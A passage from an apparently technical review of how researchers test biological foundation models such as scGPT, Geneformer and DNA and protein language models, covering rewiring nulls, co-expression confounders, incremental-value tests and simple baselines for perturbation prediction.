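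$$\text{links} - \text{genes} + \text{separate pieces}.$$

Rewiring keeps the number of links and genes the same, so the number of cycles also stays the same unless the graph splits into pieces or separate pieces join. But rewiring reduces the number of cycles that triangles fill in. In a nearest-neighbour graph, two neighbours of the same gene are usually close to each other and therefore often linked, which creates many triangles. After rewiring, two neighbours of the same gene are rarely linked, so most cycles stay open.

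An artificial example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 350 genes form a perfect ring, with each linked to the six nearest on either side. The 2,100 links create 2,100 − 350 + 1 = 1,751 independent cycles. Triangles fill all of these except the one around the ring. If distance is the number of links on the shortest path, that loop is born at 1 and dies at 20, so the total persistence is 19. A randomly rewired version has about 220 triangles, each of which can fill at most one cycle, so about 1,500 loops remain open. Nearly all of them close at a distance of 2, because by then each gene is linked to about a third of the others. Each of these loops therefore adds 1 to the total persistence, which comes to about 1,500.

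The ring is as clear a loop as an embedding could contain, yet it fails the rewiring test by a factor of almost 80. It would pass a test based on the longest-lived loop, 19 against about 1.

The paper does not explain how the agent turned a rewired graph back into distances, so it is unclear how far this problem affects the 24 failed tests. If the agent used path lengths or something similar, the test may have been impossible to pass. The failures are therefore weak evidence that degree produced the loops. The case for meaningful loops is still poor, because they clearly beat only one null, which almost any embedding would beat.

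Other rewiring schemes preserve more of a network's structure. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026), a study of the wiring of a fly larva's brain, notes that ordinary rewiring destroys the network's communities, or groups of densely linked neurons. For one result, it therefore adds a null that swaps two connections only if their source neurons share a class and their target neurons share a class. This preserves the number of connections between each pair of the 18 classes, as well as each neuron's degree. A similar null for genes could preserve the number of links within and between known groups, which would show whether a pattern depends on more than the broad grouping.

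### Distances after matching on co-expression

Kendiukhov also asked whether the embedding places regulators near their targets. The simplest measure is straight-line distance. An alternative is diffusion distance, which compares random walks that start at each of two genes and move from neighbour to neighbour for a few steps. The genes are close if their walks are likely to end up in much the same places.

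Diffusion distance raised the AUROC by only 0.017, which means it would correctly order about 17 more of every 1,000 comparisons between a regulatory pair and a non-regulatory one. Under permutation matched on co-expression and node degree, the gain fell to 0.008, so these two factors account for roughly half of it. The gain was also no longer significant in two of the three datasets.

The remaining 0.008 may be real, but tests of this size can hardly detect it. The companion paper used 589 regulatory pairs and 2,351 others. With those numbers, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about

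$$\sqrt{\frac{589 + 2351 + 1}{12 \times 589 \times 2351}} \approx 0.013,$$

even if the pairs were independent, which they aren't, because many share a gene. The difference between two distances measured on the same pairs has a smaller error, but probably not a negligible one. The agent also tried random walks of 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps and kept the best, which favours diffusion distance unless the null includes the same choice.

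Matching may also not have controlled for all co-expression. The agent measured co-expression in the same tissue as the embeddings, but scGPT was trained on 33 million cells. Two genes that are unrelated in lung cells may be strongly co-expressed elsewhere, and the model could place them close together for that reason.

The companion paper used regression instead of matching. For each gene pair, Kendiukhov predicted closeness from co-expression, then tested whether regulatory pairs were closer than predicted. The analysis used the directions that contain most of the variance, numbered from largest to smallest. In directions 2 to 4, regulatory pairs were no closer than predicted in any of the 12 layers. In directions 5 to 7, a signal remained in the first layer, with a rank correlation of 0.148, equivalent to an AUROC of 0.574. This is the best evidence in the two papers for regulatory information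 beyond co-expression. However, it comes from 195 genes, and a straight-line regression can miss a curved relationship between closeness and co-expression. The companion paper also tested 183 hypotheses without correcting for multiple comparisons.

The sparse autoencoder study also found that both models mainly encode co-expression and pathways, and *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) reports the same for attention. Both studies are also Kendiukhov's, so neither is independent confirmation.

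Activity level is another possible confounder. Deleting very active genes from a cell will probably move the cell's embedding further than deleting less active ones, whatever their function. *Graph-structured joint-embedding prediction for single-cell transcriptomics* (2026) therefore pairs each group of genes with a random set of the same size, with similar average activity and a similar chance of being detected in a cell. Only movement beyond what deleting the random set causes counts as the group's effect.

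### Large effects that vanished

The gain from diffusion distance was small, and half of it remained. A measure that Kendiukhov calls bridge curvature had a much larger gain, which disappeared. It raised the AUROC by 0.079 on average and improved it in all 24 test runs, but its gain exceeded the null in none of six combinations of dataset and split. Another hypothesis had a gain of 0.112 and exceeded the null in one of six. At least 15 hypotheses had gains above 0.03 that disappeared in this way.

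The 24 runs used the same model and databases and overlapping kinds of data, so their consistency is weaker evidence than 24 independent runs would give. A bias in the method would appear in every run, just as a real effect would. Repeating the test on real data therefore won't show whether scrambled data would also produce a gain of 0.08.

Adding biological information raised the gain but made results less likely to beat the null. One of the strongest hypotheses had a gain of 0.094 and beat its nulls in every combination. As the agent added protein interactions and shared gene functions from other databases, the gain rose as high as 0.134, while the share of combinations that beat the null fell to 2 of 9 and then to zero. The extra features helped predict regulation, but they helped about as much in the null data.

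### Signed regulation

The hypothesis with an initial gain of 0.094 concerns the sign of regulation, meaning whether a transcription factor activates or represses its target. The agent divided the genes into communities, groups with many links among themselves in the nearest-neighbour graph. It then built features from TRRUST, which records these signs. The features included whether two genes share a regulator with a known sign, and whether their community assignments fit that sign.

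These features outperformed the null in all 22 test runs. One null shuffled the signs but preserved which transcription factor each belonged to, and another used decoy motifs matched on degree. Kendiukhov considers this the screen's strongest finding.

The evaluation may be circular because TRRUST supplied both the features and some of the labels. If TRRUST lists gene A as a regulator of B and C, then B and C share a known regulator. Biologists have studied some genes far more than others, so a pair with one entry in the database is more likely to have another, such as B regulating C. A feature taken from the database can therefore predict its other entries without any information from scGPT. Keeping transcription factors out of the training data doesn't prevent this if the agent used the whole database to compute the test features.

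The sign-shuffling null partly addresses this problem. It keeps the same database entries and changes only their signs, so any advantage from merely having an entry should also appear in the null. The excess over this null is therefore better evidence than the gain of 0.094, which may include that advantage.

A researcher could test whether scGPT contributes anything by keeping the TRRUST features and taking the communities from an untrained copy of the model. If the gain stayed the same, it would come from the database or the input cells. The screen's hierarchy of nulls doesn't include an untrained model, so it can't show that training produced any of these patterns.

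### The strict audit and the immune signal

For the final audit, the agent took the 95th percentile from every type of null and required results to exceed the highest of these values. On average, results fell short by 0.005, though they passed in three of nine groups of tests.

Kendiukhov calls this the most conservative possible threshold. But beating the highest of several thresholds is the same as beating each of them, so a result that has already passed every null at the 5% level will also pass the audit. The strongest signals reportedly beat every null tried on them individually but become marginal when tested against all the nulls together. For the same result on the same data, this can only happen if some of the nulls had not been tried before. The audit is strict mainly because most hypotheses had previously been tested against only one or two types of null.

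Immune cells passed by 0.012 on average, while lung fell short by 0.008 and external-lung by 0.023. Several other hypotheses also held up only in immune cells. Kendiukhov suggests that immune cells' unusually distinct programmes of gene activity might be easier for a model to separate, and that the databases may cover immune regulation better, leaving more errors in the lung labels.

A third possibility is that the search itself inflated the results. Results were worst on external-lung, the dataset kept out of tuning, as we would expect if the agent had gradually adapted its methods to the other two. Three datasets are too few to separate this effect from ordinary differences between tissues.

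The screen is a single-author preprint in which an AI agent wrote the experiments and judged the results, and it does not seem to have been independently replicated. Its positive findings are therefore best treated as hypotheses. The failures are more useful because they show that effects with impressive averages and perfect consistency can disappear under a stronger null, although the rewiring example shows that a problem with the null can also cause a failure.

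### Rewired gene networks in a simulation

Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, avoided incomplete databases by simulating cells with a known regulatory network of 128 genes, each with ten regulators. They trained scGPT from scratch on 8 million of these cells, then trained it with an added module to predict how activity changes when one gene is perturbed. They used a method that divides each prediction among the inputs that contributed to it, rather than measuring distances between embeddings, and asked whether a perturbed gene's direct targets got high scores.

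The null distribution comes from rewiring the true regulatory network 999 times while leaving the model's scores unchanged. The problem with loops doesn't arise because the rewiring changes the labels, not a graph built from the embedding. Each gene keeps its number of regulators and targets, and the test checks whether the scores match the real network better than the rewired ones.

With the whole network as the reference, the contribution of the perturbed gene's own activity identified direct targets better than all 999 rewired networks, giving a p-value of 0.001, the lowest possible with that many networks. The effect was modest, and the scores did not indicate whether a gene increased or decreased its target's activity.

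Rezaei Jafari and colleagues then simulated a realistic case where a biologist knows only part of the network. For each perturbation, they took the six genes that responded most and revealed which were direct targets. They then counted how many of these known targets the model ranked among its top 20 genes. The model scored higher than the random-target and shuffled-perturbation controls, but not significantly higher than the rewired-network control.

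Suppose the model ranks all six strongly responding genes in its top 20. The top 20 then includes every known target among those six, and changing which of the six are labelled as targets doesn't alter that. If the targets were random genes from the other 127, the top 20 would include only 20/127, or 16%, of them. Beating random targets therefore shows that the model ranks strongly responding genes highly, but not that it separates direct targets from genes affected indirectly.

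### Short sequences as a control for DNA models

Many functional stretches of DNA contain characteristic short sequences, and counting these can predict a lot, so tests of DNA models need to rule out this simpler explanation. Civale, Bagdanov and Magi (2026), in *What DNA Foundation Models Learn Beyond Sequence Composition*, tested five models on 57 classification tasks, such as recognising promoters, the regions where a cell starts to read a gene. Their baseline used only the frequencies of all 4,096 possible six-letter sequences, or 6-mers, not their positions.

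They trained one classifier on the 6-mer frequencies alone and another on the frequencies plus the model's embedding. The embedding's incremental value is the difference in performance between the two, measured by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). An MCC of 0 means no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Civale and colleagues also shuffled the DNA while keeping its exact 6-mer counts. A simpler version with two-letter sequences shows how this works. Each letter is a place, and each two-letter sequence is a one-way road between places. ACAGA uses the roads AC, CA, AG and GA once each. AGACA takes a different route over the same roads, so it contains the same two-letter sequences in a different order. For 6-mers, the places are five-letter strings and the roads are the 6-mers.

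| Model | Tasks on which 6-mers alone beat the embedding alone | Mean change in MCC from adding the embedding | Tasks improved | Mean MCC lost after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTv3 | 13 of 57 | +0.072 | 46 of 57 | 0.079 |
| Caduceus | 26 of 57 | +0.022 | 35 of 57 | not tested |
| HyenaDNA | 40 of 57 | −0.016 | 18 of 57 | 0.030 |
| DNABERT-2 | 44 of 57 | −0.034 | 18 of 57 | 0.013 |
| Evo2-1B | 52 of 57 | −0.075 | 8 of 57 | not tested |

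NTv3's advantage survives both controls. Adding its embedding to the 6-mer counts improves performance on most tasks, and part of NTv3's performance depends on sequence order. HyenaDNA's embedding also depends on sequence order, but adding it to the counts doesn't improve performance on average. An embedding can therefore contain information that shuffling destroys but that doesn't help with the task.

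The last column comes from classifiers retrained on shuffled sequences. Without retraining, NTv3 lost 0.143, nearly twice its loss with retraining. The extra loss probably occurs because the original classifier had never seen embeddings of shuffled DNA, so the smaller loss is the better estimate of how much order matters.

The negative values in the table reflect how the classifier handles weak features, not a loss of information. An ideal classifier would ignore useless inputs, but Civale and colleagues used a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each consider a random selection of features at every step. Evo2-1B adds 1,920 features to the 4,096 6-mer frequencies, so nearly a third of each selection comes from the embedding, and weak features take the place of better ones. The results apply only to averaged embeddings from the last layer. A model might do better with an earlier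 layer or with further training on the task.

*Probing 3D Chromatin Structure Awareness in Evo2 DNA Language Model* (Lee, 2026) tests whether a larger version of Evo2 has learned how DNA folds inside the cell nucleus. The protein CTCF binds to particular sequences and helps hold distant parts of the DNA together in loops. Lee altered sequences that matter for folding, made matched random alterations as a control, and compared how each changed the probability that Evo2 assigned to the DNA. The changes in probability did not distinguish the two kinds of alteration. Lee concludes that the model has learned the local sequence patterns that CTCF binds to, but not the larger folded structure.

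### Viral proteins and perplexity

In protein models, a comparable confounder is how well the model predicts a protein's sequence. The ESM protein language models, for example, are trained on sequence data in which viruses are underrepresented, so a probe that separates viral from cellular proteins might only be detecting that the model predicts viral proteins poorly. Researchers measure prediction difficulty as perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns lower probability to the correct amino acids.

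In *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models*, Bigot, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) found that the dominant direction in ESM's embeddings follows perplexity, running from well-modelled cellular proteins through viral proteins to shuffled and random sequences. But a linear classifier could still separate viral proteins better than perplexity and simple sequence features allowed. This remaining signal may not be specific to viruses. Related viruses have similar proteins, so the classifier could be recognising a few large families. A stricter test would hold out whole families from training.

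## Simple baselines for gene regulation and perturbation prediction

Civale and colleagues measured how much a DNA model's embedding adds to a classifier that already uses 6-mer counts. The same test works for models of gene activity, where the simple features are how active each gene is and how much its activity varies from cell to cell.

### How an incremental-value test works

Suppose a researcher wants to predict which genes change their activity when another gene is switched off. Let $y$ be 1 for a gene that changes and 0 for one that doesn't, let $x$ stand for the simple features, and let $s$ be a score taken from the network. The researcher fits two models to the same training data:

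$$\log\frac{P(y=1)}{P(y=0)} = \alpha + \beta x \qquad\text{and}\qquad \log\frac{P(y=1)}{P(y=0)} = \alpha' + \beta' x + \gamma s.$$

The incremental value of $s$ is the larger model's gain in AUROC on held-out data.

A score can predict well on its own and still have no incremental value. Suppose 1,000 genes have highly variable activity and 1,000 have stable activity. When another gene is switched off, 5% of the variable genes and 0.6% of the stable ones respond. A network gives high scores to 70% of the variable genes and 30% of the stable ones, regardless of which ones respond. About 37 of the 1,000 high-scoring genes then respond, compared with about 19 of the 1,000 low-scoring ones. But among variable genes, and likewise among stable ones, those with high and low scores respond at the same rate, so the network adds nothing for a researcher who already knows which genes are variable.

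Matched permutation would also find no effect here. The tests differ when a small effect remains, because with enough data even a useless effect will be significant in a permutation test, whereas the incremental value measures its size. The network may still contain the information when the increment is zero, because the simple features may already supply it or the classifier may be unable to use the score, as with the random forests that did worse when Civale and colleagues added an embedding.

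### Attention scores and gene variance

In each layer of a transformer, several attention heads compute how much each item's vector should take from every other item's. In Geneformer the items are genes, so a head produces a weight for every pair of genes in a cell. Some biologists use large weights as evidence that one gene regulates the other.

Kendiukhov tested this use in February 2026, in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*. The main data came from an experiment in which other researchers had used CRISPRi to suppress 2,024 genes, one per cell, in more than 640,000 cells from K562, a human leukaemia line. For each suppressed gene, Kendiukhov ranked the other genes by attention weight and checked whether the top-ranked genes were the ones whose activity had changed.

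Attention in layer 13 of Geneformer had an average AUROC of 0.704 across 280 suppressed genes. Kendiukhov had chosen that layer in advance, using brain data. Correlation between the two genes' activity, computed from 2,000 unperturbed K562 cells, scored 0.703, so the network did no better despite being trained on 30 million cells.

The variance of a gene's activity scored 0.881, its average activity about 0.84, and the share of cells in which it went undetected about 0.81. These figures come from 151 suppressed genes, and variance scored a similar 0.887 in a later analysis of 269. None of these features depends on which gene the experimenters suppressed, so each ranks the genes in the same order in every experiment. Such a fixed ranking still predicted the results of hundreds of experiments much better than attention did.

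Part of the reason is probably how the study defined a change. A gene counted as changed if its activity shifted by more than a set amount and the shift was statistically significant. Very active genes are easier to measure, and variable genes shift more easily, so both kinds meet these criteria more often.

For the incremental-value test, Kendiukhov paired each of the 280 suppressed genes with 1,999 possible responders, for a total of 559,720 pairs. About 2.8% of them were positive. The three gene-level features together reached an AUROC of 0.895 on suppressed genes that were not in the training data. Adding attention lowered this by 0.0004, and adding correlation lowered it by 0.002.

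The 559,720 pairs are far from independent, since each suppressed gene appears in 1,999 of them. Kendiukhov therefore resampled whole suppressed genes to get the margin of error. The 95% interval for attention still ran only from −0.001 to 0, which is good evidence against any useful gain. The result also held when the test genes were new to the classifier, and with boosted decision trees, which can combine features in more complex ways. The largest gain in any version was 0.009, an improvement of less than 4%, on a measure that gives more weight to the top of the ranking.

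Kendiukhov also ran a less convincing check, pairing each gene that changed with five that didn't but had similar activity, variance and detection. In this matched set, attention scored 0.609 alone and again added nothing to the gene-level features. If the matching had worked, those features could not have predicted which genes changed, and attention's 0.609 would have been an improvement. The set contains fewer than three unchanged genes for each changed one, so many must have been matched more than once, and the matching was probably incomplete.

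The test also has limits that better matching wouldn't remove. When a gene's activity changes after another is suppressed, the effect may be direct or may pass through several other genes, and this benchmark counts both. Variance doesn't identify which gene regulates which, even when it scores well. Kendiukhov also had no positive control, a score known to contain real regulatory links, to show that the test could detect them. In a separate comparison on brain cells, two algorithms designed to infer regulation scored 0.523 and 0.526 against databases of known links, and attention scored 0.524. Since those algorithms did as badly as attention, the databases may be a poor match for the tissue.

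### Removing gene-level features from attention

Attention does agree with the TRRUST database of regulatory links to some extent, with an AUROC of 0.66 in K562 cells. Kendiukhov used residualisation to find out why. This method predicts each pair's attention score from the genes' expression features, subtracts the prediction, and tests what is left:

$$\tilde{s} = s - f(x).$$

To avoid overfitting, the function $f$ is always fitted on other pairs than the ones it is applied to.

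The AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.54, so about 76% of the signal above chance disappeared. Correlation barely changed, from 0.63 to 0.62. The expression features explained at most 23% of the variation in attention scores, but that was the part that agreed with TRRUST. Node degree may overlap with these features, since Kendiukhov found an average AUROC of 0.63 when comparing attention with degree-preserving rewirings of TRRUST.

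These results don't support the claim in the paper's title that attention captures co-expression. In a supplementary analysis, Kendiukhov controlled for the correlation between the two genes' activity rather than gene-level features, and 97% of the association between attention and TRRUST remained. Kendiukhov concludes there that the main confounder is properties of single genes, not co-expression between pairs. The journal version, which Rezaei Jafari and colleagues cite, appeared in *BMC Genomics* in July 2026 with a narrower title, which claims only that attention scores "add no incremental value over gene-level features" for predicting which genes respond.

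A control for single-gene properties removed most of this signal, whereas matching on co-expression, as in the gene-embedding screen, would have left nearly all of it.

### Switching off the "regulatory" heads

Kendiukhov also tested whether the Geneformer heads that agree best with TRRUST do anything important, by setting their output to zero and measuring again how well attention predicted the genes that respond. Removing the top 5, 10 or 20 of the 324 heads left the AUROC at 0.703 or 0.704, and removing the top 50 lowered it to 0.701, which was not a significant change. Removing 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697, a small but highly significant drop. Kendiukhov concluded that the "regulatory" heads matter less than random ones.

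This conclusion is doubtful. Removing 50 random heads had no significant effect, and removing five random heads had a significant effect for only one of the three sets tested. The damage from removing 20 therefore seems to depend on which heads were in the set.

The measurement may also have been unable to detect the effect of removing many of the top heads. The starting AUROC of 0.704 is the score of attention in layer 13. If the experiment always read attention from that layer, changes later in the network couldn't affect the result. This would explain why removing all 18 heads in layer 14 changed the AUROC by exactly zero. It would also explain why removing the feed-forward blocks (the other main component of each layer) in layers 13 to 15 changed nothing, since the block in layer 13 comes after that layer's attention. Removing the earlier block in layer 8 lowered the score. Agreement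 with TRRUST peaks in layers 15 and 16, so many of the "regulatory" heads probably come too late to affect the score.

Kendiukhov also made the top ten heads spread their attention evenly over all genes, which changed the network's final output 23 times as much as doing the same to ten random heads. The paper uses this to show that the interventions had an effect, but the figure also suggests that these heads matter more to the output than random ones. The incremental-value result doesn't depend on the ablations, but it gets little support from them.

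### Results in other cells

In RPE1 cells, a line from the human retina, attention in layer 15 had an AUROC of 0.748 over more than a thousand suppressed genes, compared with 0.658 for correlation. On its own, this would look like evidence that Geneformer had learned regulation that correlation misses.

Kendiukhov then repeated the other tests on 3.8 million RPE1 pairs. Variance alone scored 0.866. The three gene-level features together scored 0.942, and adding attention raised that by 0.0001. Residualisation removed about 88% of attention's signal above chance but slightly increased correlation's. Attention seems to have outscored correlation because it follows the gene-level features more closely. Comparing two scores can't reveal this, because both may reflect the same simple feature.

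When the experimenters used a related technique to switch genes on in K562 cells, attention did worse than correlation (0.55 versus 0.65 across 77 genes). The results for T cells and neurons cover seven genes each, which is too few to interpret.

The paper also reports conflicting results for K562 cells. One comparison shows no difference between attention and correlation over the 280 suppressed genes (p = 0.73). Another, also over 280, gives attention an advantage of 0.060 (95% interval 0.040 to 0.080). The two comparisons may use different layers, since layer 15 beat correlation by 0.040 when cross-validation chose the layer, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. It is therefore unclear whether attention beats correlation in these cells. This matters less because, in RPE1 cells, attention added nothing to the gene-level features despite a large advantage over correlation.

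### Sparse autoencoder features and transcription factors

Regulatory information could be in parts of the network other than the attention weights. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov trained SAEs on the residual stream of every layer of Geneformer and scGPT and obtained more than 107,000 features.

Many of the features looked meaningful. For each one, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes that activated it most strongly and checked whether they shared an entry in any of five biological databases more often than expected by chance. About 52% of Geneformer's features passed, as did 31% of scGPT's. One early feature responded most to genes involved in cell division. Deleting a feature also had a fairly specific effect. Across 50 well-annotated features in layer 11 of Geneformer, deleting a feature disturbed the network's output for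 that feature's own genes a median of 2.4 times as much as for other genes.

Genes involved in cell division are active together, so a feature that groups them by co-expression would match the databases, and deleting it would mainly affect those genes. Neither result requires the feature to encode information about regulation.

A stricter test used the CRISPRi data. If a feature represents what a transcription factor controls, then suppressing that factor should specifically change the features linked to its known targets. This happened for 3 of 48 transcription factors. The SAEs might have missed others because their training data came from a single cell line, so Kendiukhov repeated the test with several tissues and found 5 of 48. Both results are compatible with chance. If each factor had a 5% chance of passing with no real effect, 2.4 would pass on average, and five or more would pass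 about 9% of the time.

Kendiukhov concludes that the networks' representations are the bottleneck. The multi-tissue control makes the choice of training cells a less likely explanation, but incomplete target lists would also produce low counts, as would an SAE that fails to separate regulatory information the network has.

### An average as a prediction

Researchers can test whether a network has learned gene regulation by checking its predictions, without finding where the network stores it. The usual task is to predict how every gene's activity changes when experimenters perturb a gene that was not perturbed in the training data. A network that has learned regulation should do this well.

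Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues (2025), in *Systema*, tested three methods: scGPT, GEARS, which uses known relations between genes, and CPA, which has no information about unseen genes and so served as a reference. They used ten datasets from six sources and held out a quarter of the perturbations in each. The measured effect of perturbation $X$ is the difference between two averages,

$$\Delta_X = \bar{x}_X - \bar{x}_{\text{control}},$$

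where $\bar{x}_X$ is the average activity of each gene in the perturbed cells and $\bar{x}_{\text{control}}$ the average in unperturbed ones. A common score is the Pearson correlation, across genes, between the predicted and measured $\Delta_X$.

Their simplest baseline, the perturbed mean, averages all perturbed cells in the training data and predicts that same profile for every new perturbation. It beat all three methods on all ten datasets. When they scored only the 20 genes that changed most, it matched or beat the others everywhere except on the data from one source, where scGPT did best. In a dataset where experimenters perturbed two genes at once, neither of which was in the training data, the perturbed mean still beat GEARS by 11%.

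An average can do this well because perturbed cells tend to differ from control cells in similar ways, whichever gene the experimenters perturbed. Viñas Torné and colleagues call this "systematic variation". It can come from the choice of genes. In one popular dataset, most of the perturbed genes help maintain the endoplasmic reticulum, where the cell folds many of its proteins, so the responses are alike. It can also come from a general reaction to damage. In the RPE1 data, 46% of perturbed cells were in the resting or growth phase called G1, compared with 25% of control cells, because these cells often stop dividing when their chromosomes become unstable. The difference was much smaller in K562 cells, which lack p53, a protein that helps trigger this response.

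To measure systematic variation, Viñas Torné and colleagues took the cosine of the angle between each perturbation's effect and the average effect $\bar\Delta$:

$$\cos\theta_X = \frac{\Delta_X \cdot \bar\Delta}{\lVert \Delta_X \rVert \, \lVert \bar\Delta \rVert}.$$

The score is 1 if every perturbation moves cells in the same direction, and 0 if a perturbation's effect is unrelated to the average effect. It averaged 0.76 in the endoplasmic reticulum data, 0.32 in K562, and 0.41 across the ten datasets.

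Across datasets, this measure of systematic variation correlated with the scores of scGPT (0.91) and GEARS (0.95). A close relation is almost guaranteed for the perturbed mean, which predicts the average effect. The Pearson correlation is itself a cosine, computed after subtracting each vector's average over genes, so systematic variation is roughly the score that this prediction will get. The close relation is more surprising for scGPT and GEARS, and it suggests that their predictions consist largely of the average effect.

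### Measuring against other perturbations

An invented case with two genes shows how much the average can hide. Suppose that suppressing gene A shifts their activity by (3, 1), suppressing gene B shifts it by (3, −1), and the average shift is therefore (3, 0). If a model predicts (3, −1) for A, it has the part that is specific to A backwards. The cosine with the true shift is nevertheless

$$\frac{3 \times 3 + 1 \times (-1)}{\sqrt{10}\,\sqrt{10}} = 0.8.$$

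If we subtract the average shift from both, the truth becomes (0, 1) and the prediction (0, −1), and the cosine is −1.

Viñas Torné and colleagues made the same correction by measuring each effect relative to the average of the perturbed profiles instead of the control cells. All the methods then scored low on unseen single genes, though scGPT scored slightly higher than the others on every dataset. For pairs of unseen genes, only GEARS and scGPT had average correlations that weren't negative. The correlation between the scores and systematic variation fell to 0.21.

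On this corrected score, beating the perturbed mean is no great achievement, because the baseline's prediction is almost the same as the new reference point and subtracting that reference leaves practically nothing. The other methods are better judged by how far their correlations are above zero, and most were small.

Viñas Torné and colleagues therefore added a second measure, centroid accuracy, which checks whether a predicted profile is closer to the true average for its own perturbation than to those of other perturbations. On average, the methods were barely better than the perturbed mean. scGPT did best overall, and in the K562 data it was particularly good for genes involved in basic processes such as making proteins. It also partly predicted which unseen perturbations would make chromosomes unstable, with an AUROC of 0.73, while the other methods did little better than chance.

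So some of scGPT's apparent success survives the stronger baseline, but mainly for groups of genes with similar functions and strong effects. Viñas Torné and colleagues suggest that pretraining on large atlases of cells may have helped. They could test this by training a copy of scGPT from random weights on the same perturbation data.

Systematic variation can also be a real effect of the perturbations. If suppressing a gene stops cells from dividing, a model that predicts this is right. When Viñas Torné and colleagues resampled the RPE1 cells so that perturbed and control cells had similar proportions in each phase of the cell cycle, the standard scores fell significantly, but the resampling also removed some real effects of the perturbations. This correction makes sense for testing whether a model can tell perturbations apart, but not for testing whether it can predict everything that happens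 to a cell.

### Linear baselines

*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, *Nature Methods*, August 2025) reached a similar conclusion. According to *Explicit Mechanistic Operators in Predictive Virtual Cells* (Stańczak and Niazi, 2026), the study compared five pretrained models and two other deep models with three kinds of baseline. One predicted no change, another added up the effects of single genes to predict pairs, and the third was a linear model. No deep model beat the simple baselines on unseen single genes or unseen pairs.

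The additive baseline is especially informative because it leaves out interactions between genes, which are the main reason to study genes in pairs. If suppressing gene A raises another gene's activity by 2 and suppressing gene B raises it by 1, the baseline predicts a rise of 3 when both are suppressed. A model that can't beat this baseline hasn't been shown to predict interactions.

The averaging baseline that Viñas Torné and colleagues used for pairs would predict 1.5 in this case. When both single effects are known, the two baselines always predict changes in the same direction, but one predicts a change twice as large. They therefore get identical correlation scores, even though at least one must be wrong about the size of the change. Measuring error in units of activity would distinguish them.

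The no-change baseline does well because many perturbations have small effects. Stańczak and Niazi mention three other studies that found little or no advantage for deep or pretrained models, one of which also found inconsistent labels in a widely used benchmark file. They conclude that size and pretraining alone don't make a model generalise on these tasks, but they don't rule out deep models.

### The dispute over metrics

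Miller and colleagues and Mejia and colleagues replied in 2025 that deep models do beat uninformative baselines if the metrics are better calibrated.

A model can score worse than a simple baseline because of the metric. Suppose that a perturbation changes the activity of 10 genes by 1 unit each and leaves 990 others alone. A baseline that predicts no change has a total squared error of 10. Another model predicts the 10 changes perfectly but is wrong by 0.15 for each of the other genes. Its squared error is 990 × 0.15², or about 22, so it scores worse than a baseline that misses every affected gene. A metric that gave enough extra weight to the genes that change would reverse the order.

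One way to find out whether a metric is usable is to apply it to two reference predictions, an uninformative one such as the perturbed mean and a nearly ideal one such as a repeat of the same experiment. If the mean scores 0.60 and the repeat 0.62, the metric can hardly separate good models from bad ones, and a tie between a deep model and the mean says little. The model's score can also be expressed as a position between the two:

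$$\frac{\text{model} - \text{uninformative}}{\text{repeat} - \text{uninformative}}.$$

A value of 0 means no better than the uninformative baseline and 1 means as good as repeating the experiment.

Different metrics can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues trained a combination of scGPT and another network on simulated cells. Its centroid accuracy was 0.962, meaning that its predictions were nearly always specific to the right perturbation, but its error over all genes was higher than that of the perturbed mean (0.855 against 0.606). A researcher who saw only the error would have judged the model useless. These perturbations were in the training data, so the example doesn't show how well the model predicts the effects of perturbing unseen genes.

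The two sides of the dispute also compare deep models with different baselines. An uninformative baseline, such as the average of all perturbations, lacks the information about the perturbed gene that a linear or additive model has. Both sides could therefore be right, because deep models could beat the uninformative baselines on a well-calibrated metric and still lose to a linear model.

Stańczak and Niazi point out that a metric chosen to favour the affected genes leaks information about the answer into the scoring if researchers pick those genes from the test data. They also warn against counting thousands of cells from one culture as independent observations, because this makes small differences between models look more certain than they are.

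As of September 2026, it was still unclear whether published models outperform simple baselines. In their review, Stańczak and Niazi describe a 2026 benchmark of 27 methods on 29 datasets with six metrics. The ranking depended on what the models had to generalise to, such as an unseen perturbation in a familiar cell line or a familiar perturbation in a new cell type. In another comparison, scArchon, several of nine published methods performed worse than linear or no-change baselines on some datasets, and no method was consistently best.

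Some newer papers report gains over strong baselines. TxPert, published in *Nature Biotechnology* in May 2026, uses a graph of known relations between genes. It beat additive baselines on unseen genes, unseen pairs and new cell types. The paper also compares the model's performance with how well two halves of the same experimental data agree, which gives a rough estimate of the highest score a model could reach. STATE, which learns from sets of cells instead of one cell at a time, reports gains over average and linear baselines in new cell types, but it was still a preprint in August 2026.

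TxPert's results are the stronger evidence that a model can learn more than the average effect, but they don't yet show which property of the graph is responsible. Well-studied genes have more links in such graphs, so the model might benefit from how many links each gene has rather than which genes it is linked to. Retraining the model on a degree-preserving rewiring of the graph, where each gene keeps its number of links but connects to different genes, would distinguish these explanations.

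## Rewired networks and stricter data splits in protein interaction prediction

Retraining a model on a rewired network, as suggested for TxPert, shows how much of its accuracy depends on the real links. Researchers have already done this with models that predict which proteins bind to each other. Rewiring hardly lowered the models' accuracy, but keeping similar proteins out of the test data lowered it to about chance.

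### Predicting interactions from two sequences

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. The task is to predict from two such strings whether the proteins interact. Databases list many interactions found in experiments but very few confirmed non-interactions. Researchers therefore create the negative examples, usually by pairing proteins at random or pairing proteins from different parts of the cell.

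Reported accuracies for sequence-based classifiers are mostly between 95% and 99%. *Sequence-based prediction of protein protein interaction using a deep-learning algorithm* (2017) reports 97.19% in cross-validation, and in August 2025 *ESM2_AMP* still reported about 98% on a common human dataset. These figures are surprising because binding depends on how two folded proteins fit together, and the classifiers receive only their amino acid sequences.

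In *Cracking the black box of deep sequence-based protein–protein interaction prediction*, Bernett, Blumenthal and List (2024) reviewed 32 methods, only 12 of which had public code. They retrained six deep networks on seven datasets, two yeast and five human, and considered three explanations for the high accuracies. The networks might recognise patterns that make binding possible, such as matching binding sites, learn only how often each protein interacts, or find similar proteins in the training data and copy their interactions.

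### The degree shortcut

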